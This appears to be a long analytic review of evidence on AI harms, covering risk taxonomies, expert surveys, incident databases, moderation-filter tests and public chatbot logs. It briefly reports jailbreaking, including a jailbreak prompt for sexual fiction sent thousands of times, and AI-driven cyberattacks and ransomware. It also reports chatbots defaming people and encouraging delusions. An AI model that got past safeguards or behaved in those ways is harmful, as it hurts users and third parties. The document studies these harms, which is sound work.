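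The gaps within domains are more informative. More frameworks mention cyberattacks and weapons (60%) than fraud and manipulation (37%), but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that most recent incidents involving malicious actors were frauds, scams or targeted attacks, and very few were cyberattacks. In system safety, the overwhelming majority of incidents were cases of unreliability, but the frameworks had more entries on conflicting goals and dangerous capabilities combined than on unreliability. The emphasis on rarer dangers may still be right, since one successful attack on a power grid could do more damage than thousands of scams. But a bank that wants to know what its customers already face would learn more from the incidents.

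The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident timeline* shows that the proportion of incidents involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the proportion due to unreliability fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. These trends could reflect changes in what people do with AI, or in what journalists and volunteers consider worth reporting.

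Reporting is voluntary, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the sample is biased. The Initiative says the language model agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but has not yet published the study behind this claim.

The domain categories also fit incidents poorly. They don't record some of the harms that policymakers most want to know about, such as deaths, injuries and financial losses. The tracker's developers therefore added a separate scale for the severity of harm.

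### Expert ratings of the 24 risks

The incidents cannot show how likely a future catastrophe is, so the group asked experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 people from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each of the 24 risks they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years.

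The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments took no further measures. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for cyberattacks and weapons. With "pragmatic" measures, both estimates fell to 12%, but the experts still gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance.

"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on a comparable scale, so the percentages are not estimates of the chance of mass death. They also cannot be added together, because one disaster could belong to several categories.

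Judging by the experts' ratings, the number of mentions is a poor measure of a risk's importance. Competition between developers accounts for only 1% of the repository's entries and appears in 21% of the documents, but the experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with the two risks at the top. Unfair discrimination, the risk that most frameworks mention, was not among the five they rated most severe.

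Saeri and colleagues say that these figures summarise beliefs and are not "calibrated real-world frequencies". There are good reasons to suspect the figures are too high. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Participants also rated only the risks in their own areas of expertise, and earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Even so, Saeri and colleagues found that the results were broadly consistent with estimates on forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten.

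The experts could rate only the categories they were given, and one of these, AI welfare, did not fit the severity scale. The scale covered harm to people, property, institutions and the environment, but not harm to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues told participants to adapt the column on human rights, and several replied that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The team left the AI welfare results out of its main charts and warned readers not to take the low scores as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

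## The argument that harm depends on how a system is used

The experts in that survey rated broad categories of risk rather than particular products. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, argue that nobody can tell whether an AI system is safe without considering who uses it, for what purpose and in what circumstances. Tamkin and colleagues cite this paper when they say that harms are difficult to anticipate without evidence of real use. The paper gives good reasons to collect such evidence, but most of them concern measuring harms that researchers have already thought of.

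### Three layers of evaluation

The argument comes from system safety, a branch of safety engineering. Engineers in industries that handled hazardous materials used to assess a process by working out separately how each component might fail, then combining the results. This can work when the process is tightly controlled, but it works badly when people and software interact freely, because an accident can then happen without any component breaking. For example, a hospital alarm might pass every technical test and still fail to protect patients because it sounds so often that nurses have stopped responding.

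Weidinger and colleagues apply this reasoning to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They propose evaluating each risk at three layers:

- Capability: what the system and its technical parts do, such as how often its answers are false.
- Human interaction: what happens to people who use the system or see its output, and how this differs between groups.
- Systemic impact: what happens to society, the economy and the natural environment once many people have adopted the system.

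Each layer adds context to the one before, but evaluators do not have to complete them in order. An economist could study the effects of a comparable technology before anyone has trained the new model. The layers also overlap. Poor performance for one group of users, for instance, may be an early sign of unequal effects across society.

### Misinformation at each layer

Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their main example. In May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. The system produced a convincing picture, but the harm also required people to believe it and journalists to repeat the story.

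At the capability layer, evaluators can test how often a system's output is false. TruthfulQA uses questions that many people answer wrongly to test whether a model has learned the same mistakes from human writing. Other tests check a model's statements against Wikipedia. But falsehood is a poor guide to harm. A video of a cat scuba diving, for example, is false but would fool hardly anyone. Evaluators can also measure how realistic the output looks, although one common automatic score for images correlates poorly with people's judgements of quality.

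Researchers studying the human interaction layer test whether the output deceives people. They ask participants to tell true claims from false ones, or measure whether reading a text changes their opinions. Several studies cited by Weidinger and colleagues found that AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than misinformation written by humans. In one study, people were better at spotting a faked video when the person in it matched their own demographic group, so results from a narrow group of participants could be misleading for everyone else.

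The third layer concerns effects such as a loss of trust in the media or a growing share of false material in what people read. These effects take time and many users to appear, and they usually have several causes. For example, public trust might fall after a chatbot's release because of an election scandal. Researchers can sometimes separate a system's effect from other causes by comparing places that differ in their access to it. One team did this for a generative AI system by comparing activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions.

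### How few evaluations went beyond the model

To find out how often researchers worked at each layer, Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations that they and the reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included an evaluation if someone had applied it to a generative AI system and published the results. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that 85.6% of the evaluations tested capability, 9.1% tested human interaction and 5.3% tested systemic impact.

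These shares probably exaggerate the imbalance somewhat. Companies test products on users but seldom publish the results, as the 2023 paper acknowledges. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring method) is also much cheaper to run than a year-long observational study in a hospital. Each would count as one evaluation, even if the hospital study taught people far more.

In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the first survey, repeated it with a more systematic search. They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations, read the documentation of major models, followed citations and invited submissions through an online form. They found more than 200 evaluations in English-language publications from January 2018 to 15 December 2023.

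They described three gaps. The "context gap" was the shortage of evaluations beyond the capability layer. The "modality gap" was the concentration on text, with only four evaluations of audio output and none of video. The "risk gap" was the shortage of evaluations for malicious use, loss of human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Tests for the better-covered risks were also narrow. Of the 95 evaluations of stereotypes and toxic content, 23% measured bias through associations between two genders and various occupations, a method that would not detect prejudice about religion or disability.

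The context gap was smaller for two of the areas with the fewest evaluations overall: harms to autonomy, and harms to society and the environment. Evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were more common in these areas. Job losses, for example, are hard to study from a model's output alone, so researchers who studied them had little choice but to look beyond it.

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reported that under 6% of the evaluations in this second review covered human interaction and under 10% covered broader context. The first survey reported the reverse. Someone may have swapped the figures, since the two searches ended only about two months apart. In both versions, roughly 85% of the evaluations covered only capability.

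It is unclear whether the balance has changed since, because the nearest later reviews counted different things. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks chosen in advance, and 68% used a single exchange with the model rather than a longer conversation. But a review of benchmarks would miss any growth in field studies or experiments with users. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources published after release. They found that developers were reporting less about bias and environmental impact than before, but they excluded evaluations of effects on people and society, so their review can't show whether the balance has changed either.

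Some evidence suggests that the problem persists. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and found a disconnect between how useful benchmarks are meant to be and how useful they are for evaluating deployed systems. Five interviews cannot establish a trend, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes a gap between pre-release test results and real-world performance.

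### Two versions of the argument

There is a strong and a weak version of the claim that harms are hard to anticipate without usage data. The strong version can be written as follows:

1. Whether a sociotechnical harm happens depends on the context in which people use a system.
2. Nobody can anticipate such a harm without knowing that context.
3. Only usage data can reveal the context.
4. Therefore, nobody can anticipate sociotechnical harms without usage data.

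The weak version keeps the first premise and changes the others:

1. Whether a sociotechnical harm happens depends on the context in which people use a system.
2. To estimate how large such harms are, rank them, or list them all, one has to know which contexts occur and how often.
3. Only usage data can show this.
4. Therefore, nobody can size, rank or fully list sociotechnical harms without usage data.

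Tamkin and colleagues wrote that it was "difficult" to anticipate effects "fully", not that it was impossible. The stronger claim is still worth testing, because if effects could not be anticipated at all, every framework written before a product's release would be guesswork.

The first premise is sound, and the Pentagon picture illustrates it. The second premise of the strong version is false. A person can anticipate a harm by imagining a plausible context, without knowing that it has occurred. In a report published almost a year before ChatGPT's release, DeepMind's researchers imagined a user confiding in a chatbot as if it were a therapist. One correct forecast refutes the claim that nobody can make one, and the frameworks for agents and assistants contained several.

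The third premise fails too, if "usage data" means evidence from deployed systems, because people can also learn about context from experiments, interviews and earlier technologies. A defender of the strong version could reply that these are all observations of people using something, and so count as usage data in a broad sense. The premise would then hold, but the argument would be no objection to the frameworks, since they already use such data. Gabriel and colleagues, for example, drew on studies of voice assistants and companion chatbots.

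### Which version the 2023 paper supports

The 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues contradicts the strong version of this argument. They write in the introduction that risks from generative AI "have been identified", through both foresight research and records of observed harm, and that the next step is to evaluate them. In the misinformation example, they say that societal harms "can be anticipated in foresight exercises" and mitigated before they occur, but that researchers can measure them only after deployment.

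This supports the weak version's claim about size. Two papers also support its claim about a full list. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators do not test for failures they have not anticipated, and that some harms will always escape evaluation. Rauh and colleagues similarly argue that, without context, "it is only possible to measure what has already been anticipated".

Tamkin and colleagues therefore cite the 2023 paper fairly if they mean that usage data helps people find and measure more harms, but the citation would be misleading as evidence that foresight does not work. The paper's call for context is also broader than a call for conversation logs. The paper lists passive monitoring of users as one of several methods, with the caveat that monitoring rarely shows what caused an effect.

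### How usage changes the size and ranking of harms

A calculation by Yu and colleagues gives a good illustration of the weak version. They started with the refusal rate of Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, on a benchmark of harmful requests. They then multiplied the share of requests that the model did not refuse by how often such content appears in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations:

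estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Their published results for violence and sexual content do not follow from this formula, so the last column below gives corrected values.

| Category | Share not refused in the test | Prevalence in WildChat | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 0.15% |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 0.90% |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 0.007% |
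| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 0.001% |

On the test alone, the model does worst on violence and extremism. When prevalence is taken into account, sexual content is about six times as frequent as violence and extremism. A developer who wanted to reduce the number of harmful answers would choose a different priority after seeing the usage data.

The estimates are rough, because real requests may be easier or harder to refuse than the ones in the benchmark. They also don't account for severity. One answer that helps someone hurt themselves could matter more than hundreds of explicit stories, and data on prevalence cannot show how much more.

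Yu and colleagues also estimated how many conversations American teenagers have with chatbots each month about suicide attempts that led to injury. They estimated 46,200 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, a difference due mainly to ChatGPT having far more teenage users. In their tests, both models responded inadequately to such scenarios 12.5% of the time, so the same failure rate could affect about 20 times as many conversations with the OpenAI model.

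They made this estimate without access to the companies' logs, using surveys, figures on each company's reach, and an assumption about how often teenagers ask for advice. The weak version of the argument is more convincing if surveys count as usage data. Surveys are less precise than logs, but outsiders can carry them out.

The argument also has exceptions. A developer can rank some harms without usage data if they differ more in severity than they plausibly could in frequency. For example, a developer can decide, without counting requests, that help with a biological weapon is a higher priority than a chatbot that swears. Harms from building a system, such as low pay for the people who label its training data, also fall outside the argument, because they do not depend on what users do.

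### Data that arrives after the harm

An obvious objection is that developers can't collect data on how people use a system until people have been exposed to it. If a developer waits for evidence in the logs that a chatbot encourages delusions, some users will already have been harmed. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that research on how AI affects people mostly describes outcomes after they have emerged.

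Weidinger and colleagues call this problem Collingridge's dilemma in their 2023 paper. Evaluators have the most influence over a technology early in its development, when their information about it is least accurate. Later they know more, but the technology is harder to change.

One reply is that reports of the first cases can protect later users. Weidinger and colleagues (2025) compare AI with medicines, which can have side effects that are nearly impossible to anticipate before release. Reports to an American database helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

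The argument that harm depends on use is a good reason to monitor a system, provided that someone reads the reports and can change the product, but a poor reason to release it untested. Medicines go through staged trials before they are sold, and Weidinger and colleagues say that measuring real-world performance does not mean waiting for harm.

The reply also fails for harms so severe that even one case is unacceptable. There is no record of a catastrophe before the first one happens, so the lack of a record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an analyst searches a million randomly chosen conversations for a certain harm and finds none. By a standard statistical rule, the analyst can be 95% confident only that the true rate is no higher than three in a million. On a service with a billion conversations a week, that could still mean up to 3,000 cases a week.

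Logs could still contain warning signs, such as failed attempts to get help with an attack. But an attacker might use a model that runs on a private computer and sends no logs. Studying people and models together under controlled conditions makes more sense for dangers of this kind. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring "harmful capability uplift", meaning how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm. Such an experiment belongs to the human interaction layer and can take place before the public has access to the model.

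### Learning about context before release

Developers can learn about the context in which a system will be used before they release it widely, which is a further objection to the claim that only usage data can provide this knowledge. They can run controlled experiments, pilot the system in one hospital or company, study a similar technology, or consult the people the system is likely to affect. These methods can reveal harms that a test of the model alone would miss, but none fully replaces observing the system in wide use.

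Experiments are usually small. If a harm affects one user in 1,000, a trial with 300 participants has only about a 26% chance of including a case. Among 100 million users, the same harm would affect 100,000 people. Participants are also often white, educated and from rich countries, so they may not resemble the people who will use the product. Experiments also need to test the same system that people will use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that access to web search changes a model's output, so results for a model without it may not apply to a product that has it.

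Pilots are more realistic but can also mislead, because some effects change when everybody adopts a system. An applicant who uses AI to write a better cover letter may get the job, but if all the applicants do it, the advantage disappears and employers may stop reading cover letters. Analogies with older technologies that are already widespread avoid this problem, but they are reliable only to the extent that the technologies are similar.

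Consulting affected communities can reveal harms that test designers would not have thought of, and Yu and colleagues recommend asking these communities whether test scenarios match their experience. But consultation takes up people's time, and Rauh and colleagues note that some communities may not want to take part, especially if inclusion means surveillance.

A newer approach simulates the users. In ImpactBench, one language model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the model under test, and another model judges the result. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran 48,540 of these conversations with ten models, and the models avoided the harmful behaviours in only 53.1% of the relevant evaluations. When experts reviewed a sample of the judge's verdicts, their majority view agreed with the judge 83.3% of the time.

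The researchers built the scenarios to test for particular problems, so the 53.1% figure does not mean that nearly half of real conversations are harmful. The benchmark also measures only what models do, because simulated users cannot show effects such as a teenager losing sleep or no longer seeing friends. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues thought that simulating participants was too immature a method to rely on for decisions about AI development. The method has improved since, but a simulation still covers only the situations its designers included.

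Usage data can help describe those situations. In their 2025 paper, Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a model that writes computer code. The code might pass every functional test, but monitoring after release might show that users often misunderstand and misapply it. The developer could then test whether people can read the next model's code, as well as whether it runs.

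## Taxonomies built from reported incidents

Companies rarely publish what they learn from monitoring their own systems. Outsiders can use incident databases instead, and several research teams have built taxonomies of harm from them. These taxonomies are good evidence that particular harms have happened, including some that earlier lists only anticipated, such as fraud, but they can't reliably show how common each harm is.

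### How a case enters a database

The AI Incident Database is modeled on similar databases in aviation and computer security. An editor reviews each submitted report before it becomes part of a numbered incident. By mid-November 2026, the numbering had reached 1,828.

Each numbered incident adds one to the total, however much harm it involved. Incident 1824 is a romance scam in Taiwan, whose organisers allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million). In incident 1825, a self-driving bus in Japan hit a stone wall without injuring anyone.

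People also review the entries in the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) say it holds more than 1,500 incidents and issues, drawn from over 10,000 media, research, legal and other reports. They used these entries to test and revise a taxonomy of nine categories and 69 subcategories, written for the general public as well as for experts.

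The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 19,660 entries in early December 2026, but that total is not a count of separate harms. The monitor includes hazards that have not harmed anyone. Recent entries include a speech by the head of MI6 about the dangers of AI and Tesla's plan to offer self-driving cars worldwide. Two entries dated 4 December appear to describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin.

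A database's contents also depend on what its editors choose to research. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, compared with 108 in Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026. During the later period, Atherton noticed AI-generated videos about Kosovo's election and searched back through local news for older cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 incidents in the roundup's political group concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur. A similar search would probably have found cases in many other countries.

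### Coding 499 incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) combines the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository and keeps the 499 incidents in which a generative AI system was at fault. The paper leaves out the OECD monitor because software selects the monitor's cases and its definition of an incident is broader.

For each incident they recorded the type of output, every failure that contributed, up to two groups of people harmed, and up to two harms. If an incident involved more than two harms, they kept the two most severe, so their totals undercount milder harms. Two researchers practised on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately, and discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

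The researchers sometimes could not tell whether an incident had caused any harm. In one, a chatbot convinced a woman to have her dog put down. They did not know whether this was the wrong decision, so they coded the worst case, in which it was wrong and she suffered significant harm. A taxonomy built from incidents can therefore include some harm that was only assumed.

These are the eight most common harms, followed by some less common ones:

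| Harm | Incidents | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation or identity theft | 108 | 22% |
| Political manipulation or interference | 95 | 19% |
| Loss of copyright or rights over one's likeness | 69 | 14% |
| Spreading misconceptions or false beliefs | 68 | 14% |
| Loss of confidence or trust | 58 | 12% |
| Financial loss | 52 | 10% |
| Toxic content | 48 | 10% |
| Sexualisation | 46 | 9% |
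| Loss of life | 5 | 1% |
| Job loss | 1 | 0.2% |
| Over-reliance | 1 | 0.2% |
| Addiction | 1 | 0.2% |

Li and colleagues grouped the harms into twelve categories. The largest was "autonomy", with 178 cases. That name is misleading, because 177 of the cases were impersonation or the loss of copyright and similar rights, and only one was a loss of autonomy or agency in the ordinary sense.

Most incidents hurt people or organisations that had not used the AI system. Those harmed included women who found pornographic deepfakes of themselves, companies that lost money to fraudsters imitating their executives, and magazines that stopped accepting online submissions because they received so many AI-generated stories. Only harms to reputation fell mainly on the people and organisations that had used or built the system.

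The most common failure was malicious use, which contributed to 198 incidents (40%). It was followed by problems with how developers collected and used data (86), undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as cheating by students (80), and hallucination (56). Failures often occurred together. For example, lawyers cited cases in court that a model had made up and that they had not checked. Li and colleagues described most incidents as "caused by" problems with use in their preprint, but as "associated with" them in the published version. The second wording is safer because news reports seldom contain enough detail to establish a cause.

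Li and colleagues coded only six incidents as unanticipated use, meaning that a developer had failed to foresee a plausible use of its system. This is weak evidence against the claim that harms are hard to anticipate, because the coders worked from public reports, and a journalist would rarely know what a developer had foreseen.

### How the earlier lists changed

Li and colleagues started with the harms listed by Abercrombie and colleagues and in the 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, then revised the list as they read the incidents. Their final list has 41 harms, only one of which they describe as new. This harm, "overburdening ecosystems", appeared in 26 incidents. It covers cases like that of the magazines, in which AI-generated material overwhelms a place meant for human work. Li and colleagues also expanded privacy from a single harm into a category of several harms.

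Their list of failures changed more. They started from a taxonomy of engineering failures by Raji and colleagues, but in many incidents the technology had worked as intended and a person had used it to deceive someone. They therefore added failures that arise from use.

One of the 41 harms was new, which suggests that earlier lists were fairly complete, at least for harms reported in the press. But Li and colleagues might have found more new harms if they had sorted the incidents from scratch.

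The incidents are a stronger reason to change the emphasis of the earlier lists. DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy still classed fraud and scams as anticipated risks. In the 499 incidents, financial harms were most often associated with malicious use, mainly scams, fraud and extortion using deepfakes. Part of the difference arises because DeepMind's taxonomy covered language models, whereas 280 of the 499 incidents involved images, video, audio or a combination of formats. Malicious use was the most common failure for every kind of output except text.

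Velázquez and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusions in an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI. Most of the incidents harmed the person using the system, and most of the harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to generative AI. This is plausible, since the victim of a deepfake is usually not the person who made it. But Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify their incidents, so the difference in method may also have contributed.

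### What a failure costs the deployer

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected cases differently and reached different results. They work at Giskard, which sells testing for AI systems, and they studied how failures harm the organisations that deploy chatbots. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites. They kept only 68, all of them text conversations for which the exact words, or a large part of them, were public.

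Damage to reputation was the main harm in 87% of these cases and legal liability in just over 10%. Financial loss was the main harm in only two. In one of them, Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in a promotional video. The deployer changed nothing in 69% of cases, patched the system in 19%, and shut it down in 12%. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge that the figure for reputation is high partly because they included only incidents that had become public.

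The focus on deployers also affects who counts as a victim. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot told a user that Marietje Schaake, a Dutch politician, was a terrorist. *RealHarm* treats this as a harm to Meta. Most people would consider Schaake the main victim, and a taxonomy like the one by Shelby and colleagues, which classifies harms by what happens to people, would first consider the harm to her.

More than a third of the *RealHarm* incidents involved misinformation. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 76% of the incidents to flaws in the model and 15% to intentional abuse, whereas Li and colleagues found malicious use in 40% of theirs. These results are compatible because *RealHarm* includes only published conversations with chatbots, which excludes incidents such as scams that use a cloned voice. Neither the 15% nor the 40% is an estimate of how much AI harm worldwide is deliberate.

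*RealHarm* also includes a type of failure that the DeepMind taxonomy does not list. In about 10% of incidents, the chatbot lost track of the conversation, for example by saying goodbye to a customer who had more questions. The impact was usually low, and researchers looking for serious risks have little reason to list this failure, but a company that uses a chatbot for customer service would want to know about it.

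### Would filters have caught the failures?

Le Jeune and colleagues also tested whether existing filters would have caught the 68 failures. They wrote a corrected version of each conversation, in which the chatbot behaved properly, and ran both sets through ten moderation systems. They also asked three general-purpose models to act as moderators. The table gives some of the results:

| System | Harmful conversations flagged (of 68) | Corrected conversations flagged (of 68) |
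|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

The paper's false alarm percentages are less reliable than the counts because they divide by the number of alarms instead of the number of corrected conversations. LLM Guard raised false alarms on 35 of the 68 corrected conversations, which is 51%, but the paper gives its false alarm rate as 40%.

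Some of the low scores are unsurprising, since a filter designed to detect abuse can't check whether a polite statement about a politician is true. The general-purpose models did much better, but they had advantages. Le Jeune and colleagues gave them the *RealHarm* categories to look for, and GPT-4o had written the first drafts of the corrected conversations. Their training data may also have included reports of well-known incidents. The results are good evidence that a company could not have relied on the dedicated filters alone. They don't show how well today's filters work, since newer models have replaced all three general-purpose models.

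### Misuse that needs little skill

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers only deliberate misuse of AI systems and attacks on them, so it leaves out accidents such as hallucinations. The team, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, found 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024 using a tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites, along with its own keyword search.

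The taxonomy sorts the cases into 18 tactics. Ten exploit what a system can do, such as imitating a real person or fabricating evidence. The other eight attack the system itself, for example by "jailbreaking" it (getting round its safety restrictions). Most of the attacks on systems were demonstrations by researchers.

The most common tactics were manipulating human likenesses and falsifying evidence, usually to influence opinion, commit fraud or make money. Most cases required very little technical skill. The frameworks in the AI Risk Repository, by contrast, mention cyberattacks and weapons more often than fraud and manipulation.

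Marchal and colleagues also found uses that were neither clearly malicious nor against the tools' terms of service but still raised ethical problems, particularly in political campaigning and self-promotion. Suppose a candidate uses a cloned voice to address voters in a language the candidate cannot speak. The message may be accurate, but voters could get a false impression of the candidate. A taxonomy with a heading for "malicious uses" could easily miss such uses.

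The finding that misuse takes little skill was true of early 2024 but is less reliable now. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a large cyberattack run mostly by AI, and Atherton's roundup for mid-2026 includes a ransomware operation reportedly driven by a language model. Anyone who had used the 191 cases to decide that sophisticated attacks deserved little attention would have been badly prepared for both. DeepMind's taxonomy had listed AI-written code for cyberattacks in 2021, when there was no incident to cite.

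### Harms that do not become incidents

In *Not My Voice!*, Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024) studied 35 incidents involving AI-generated speech and sorted the harms by how people were exposed to the technology. A person might be the subject of a cloned voice, interact with one, suffer because of one, or be excluded from the technology's benefits.

They found no incidents of exclusion but kept the category because earlier taxonomies included such harms and they thought cases were likely in future. A speech generator could be very useful to someone with a speech impediment, but if it doesn't work for that person, there is no event for a journalist to report. Researchers can find exclusion without anyone having to complain. For example, one study that Shelby and colleagues reviewed measured how often speech recognition misheard Black and white speakers.

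Hutiri and colleagues point out that even if they could find every relevant incident, "a harm still needs to have happened before we can capture its pathway". Someone also has to report it, and there are several reasons why this may not happen:

- Journalists prefer striking stories that readers can easily understand. Li and colleagues suspect that this leads to too many reports of deepfake impersonation and too few of problems in how developers build their systems.
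- Companies have little reason to publicise their own failures, since doing so could damage their reputation or expose them to lawsuits, as Abercrombie and colleagues note.
- People may conceal what they did. An employee who secretly uses a chatbot at work is unlikely to report its mistakes, and a successful covert propaganda campaign may never come to light.
- Some harms have no date. Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC specifies that it should be sudden. A gradual loss of critical thinking does not qualify.

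Private harms can also take a long time to be recorded. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 lists 11 incidents in which chatbots allegedly contributed to self-harm, violence, delusions or similar dangers. At least eight date from July 2025 or earlier. Some of the delay may have come from the editors, who were working through older reports at the time.

These gaps weaken the finding that generative AI mainly harms people who do not use it. A woman who discovers a pornographic deepfake of herself knows she has been wronged and has good reason to go to the police, but someone who gradually stops seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company may not think of this as harm, let alone report it. Li and colleagues accept that slow harms such as addiction and isolation may fall largely on users, which could change the balance of harm between users and non-users over time. Users' posts can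 reveal some of these harms before they reach the news.

### Why the counts are not rates

The number of reported cases of a harm depends on how many cases there are and how likely each one is to be reported:

reported cases = actual cases × share of cases reported

Incident databases count only the cases that get recorded. Suppose one in 1,000 impersonations is recorded, but only one in a million cases of over-reliance. The 108 impersonations in the study by Li and colleagues would then represent 108,000 actual cases, while the single case of over-reliance would represent a million. These rates are invented, but nobody knows the true ones, so the table could be wrong about which harms are more common, as well as how common they are.

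Even if we knew the actual number of cases, we would need a total to divide it by to calculate prevalence. Li and colleagues define prevalence as how frequently a risk causes harm in practice, and they recommend using it to set priorities. But they report it as the number of incidents in their dataset, and they admit that the dataset is probably not representative. A policymaker could reasonably conclude from their study that deepfake fraud needs attention, but not that it needs 50 times as much attention as addiction.

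The OECD measures incidents as a share of all AI news. It reports that this share has fallen, even though incidents seem to be getting more media attention. The share would fall if AI became safer, but also if newspapers printed more stories about AI companies' stock prices. Conversation logs provide a more useful total for comparison.

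## Clio: patterns in a million Claude conversations

Anthropic built Clio to analyse its conversation logs without staff reading them, and its December 2024 paper includes results from a million conversations with Claude. The tool described common uses well and found misuse that checks on single conversations had missed. It is much less useful for rare harms, and the published results contain no clear example of a harm missing from earlier frameworks.

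### The public logs that came first

Researchers outside the AI companies had already published two collections of about a million conversations each. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. Visitors did not need an account, but they had to agree twice to let the researchers publish what they typed. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses.

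Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* from 25 models between April and August 2023. Visitors to their website could chat with one model or compare two side by side, and the team regularly published model rankings to keep people interested.

Neither group of users was typical. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that most of their users were hobbyists and researchers trying the latest models. Some visitors seem to have used scripts to submit batches of nearly identical prompts. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes these conversations as evaluation sessions, in which hostile and explicit prompts tend to come early. Someone who asks for a racist joke to see whether the model refuses is a real user, but the request shouldn't be counted as demand for racist jokes.

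Zhao and colleagues suspected that most WildChat users worked in IT, that links on Reddit had brought in particular communities, and that anonymity had attracted people with requests they would not make on a site that required registration. A few people could also distort the totals. For example, 211 users sent one "jailbreak" prompt for sexual fiction 3,903 times. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both collections, shows a distinct group of conversations about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and another in WildChat in which users wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

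The effect on estimates of harm can be large. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on WildChat and several other collections, including ShareGPT, to which people upload conversations they have chosen to share:

| Collection | Source of the conversations | User messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Anonymous use of a free chatbot | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (sample of 1,000) | People testing and comparing models | 3.08% |
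| ShareGPT | Conversations that users chose to upload | 0.16% |

All three contain real conversations, but the rate in WildChat is nearly 38 times the rate in ShareGPT. Yu and colleagues used WildChat's figures to estimate how often a model would produce harmful content, so their estimate for sexual content may be far too high for an ordinary service. Their ranking of harms is probably more reliable than their estimates of how often each occurs. Sexual content was also more common than violence in LMSYS-Chat-1M, with 33,968 flagged conversations against 9,499.

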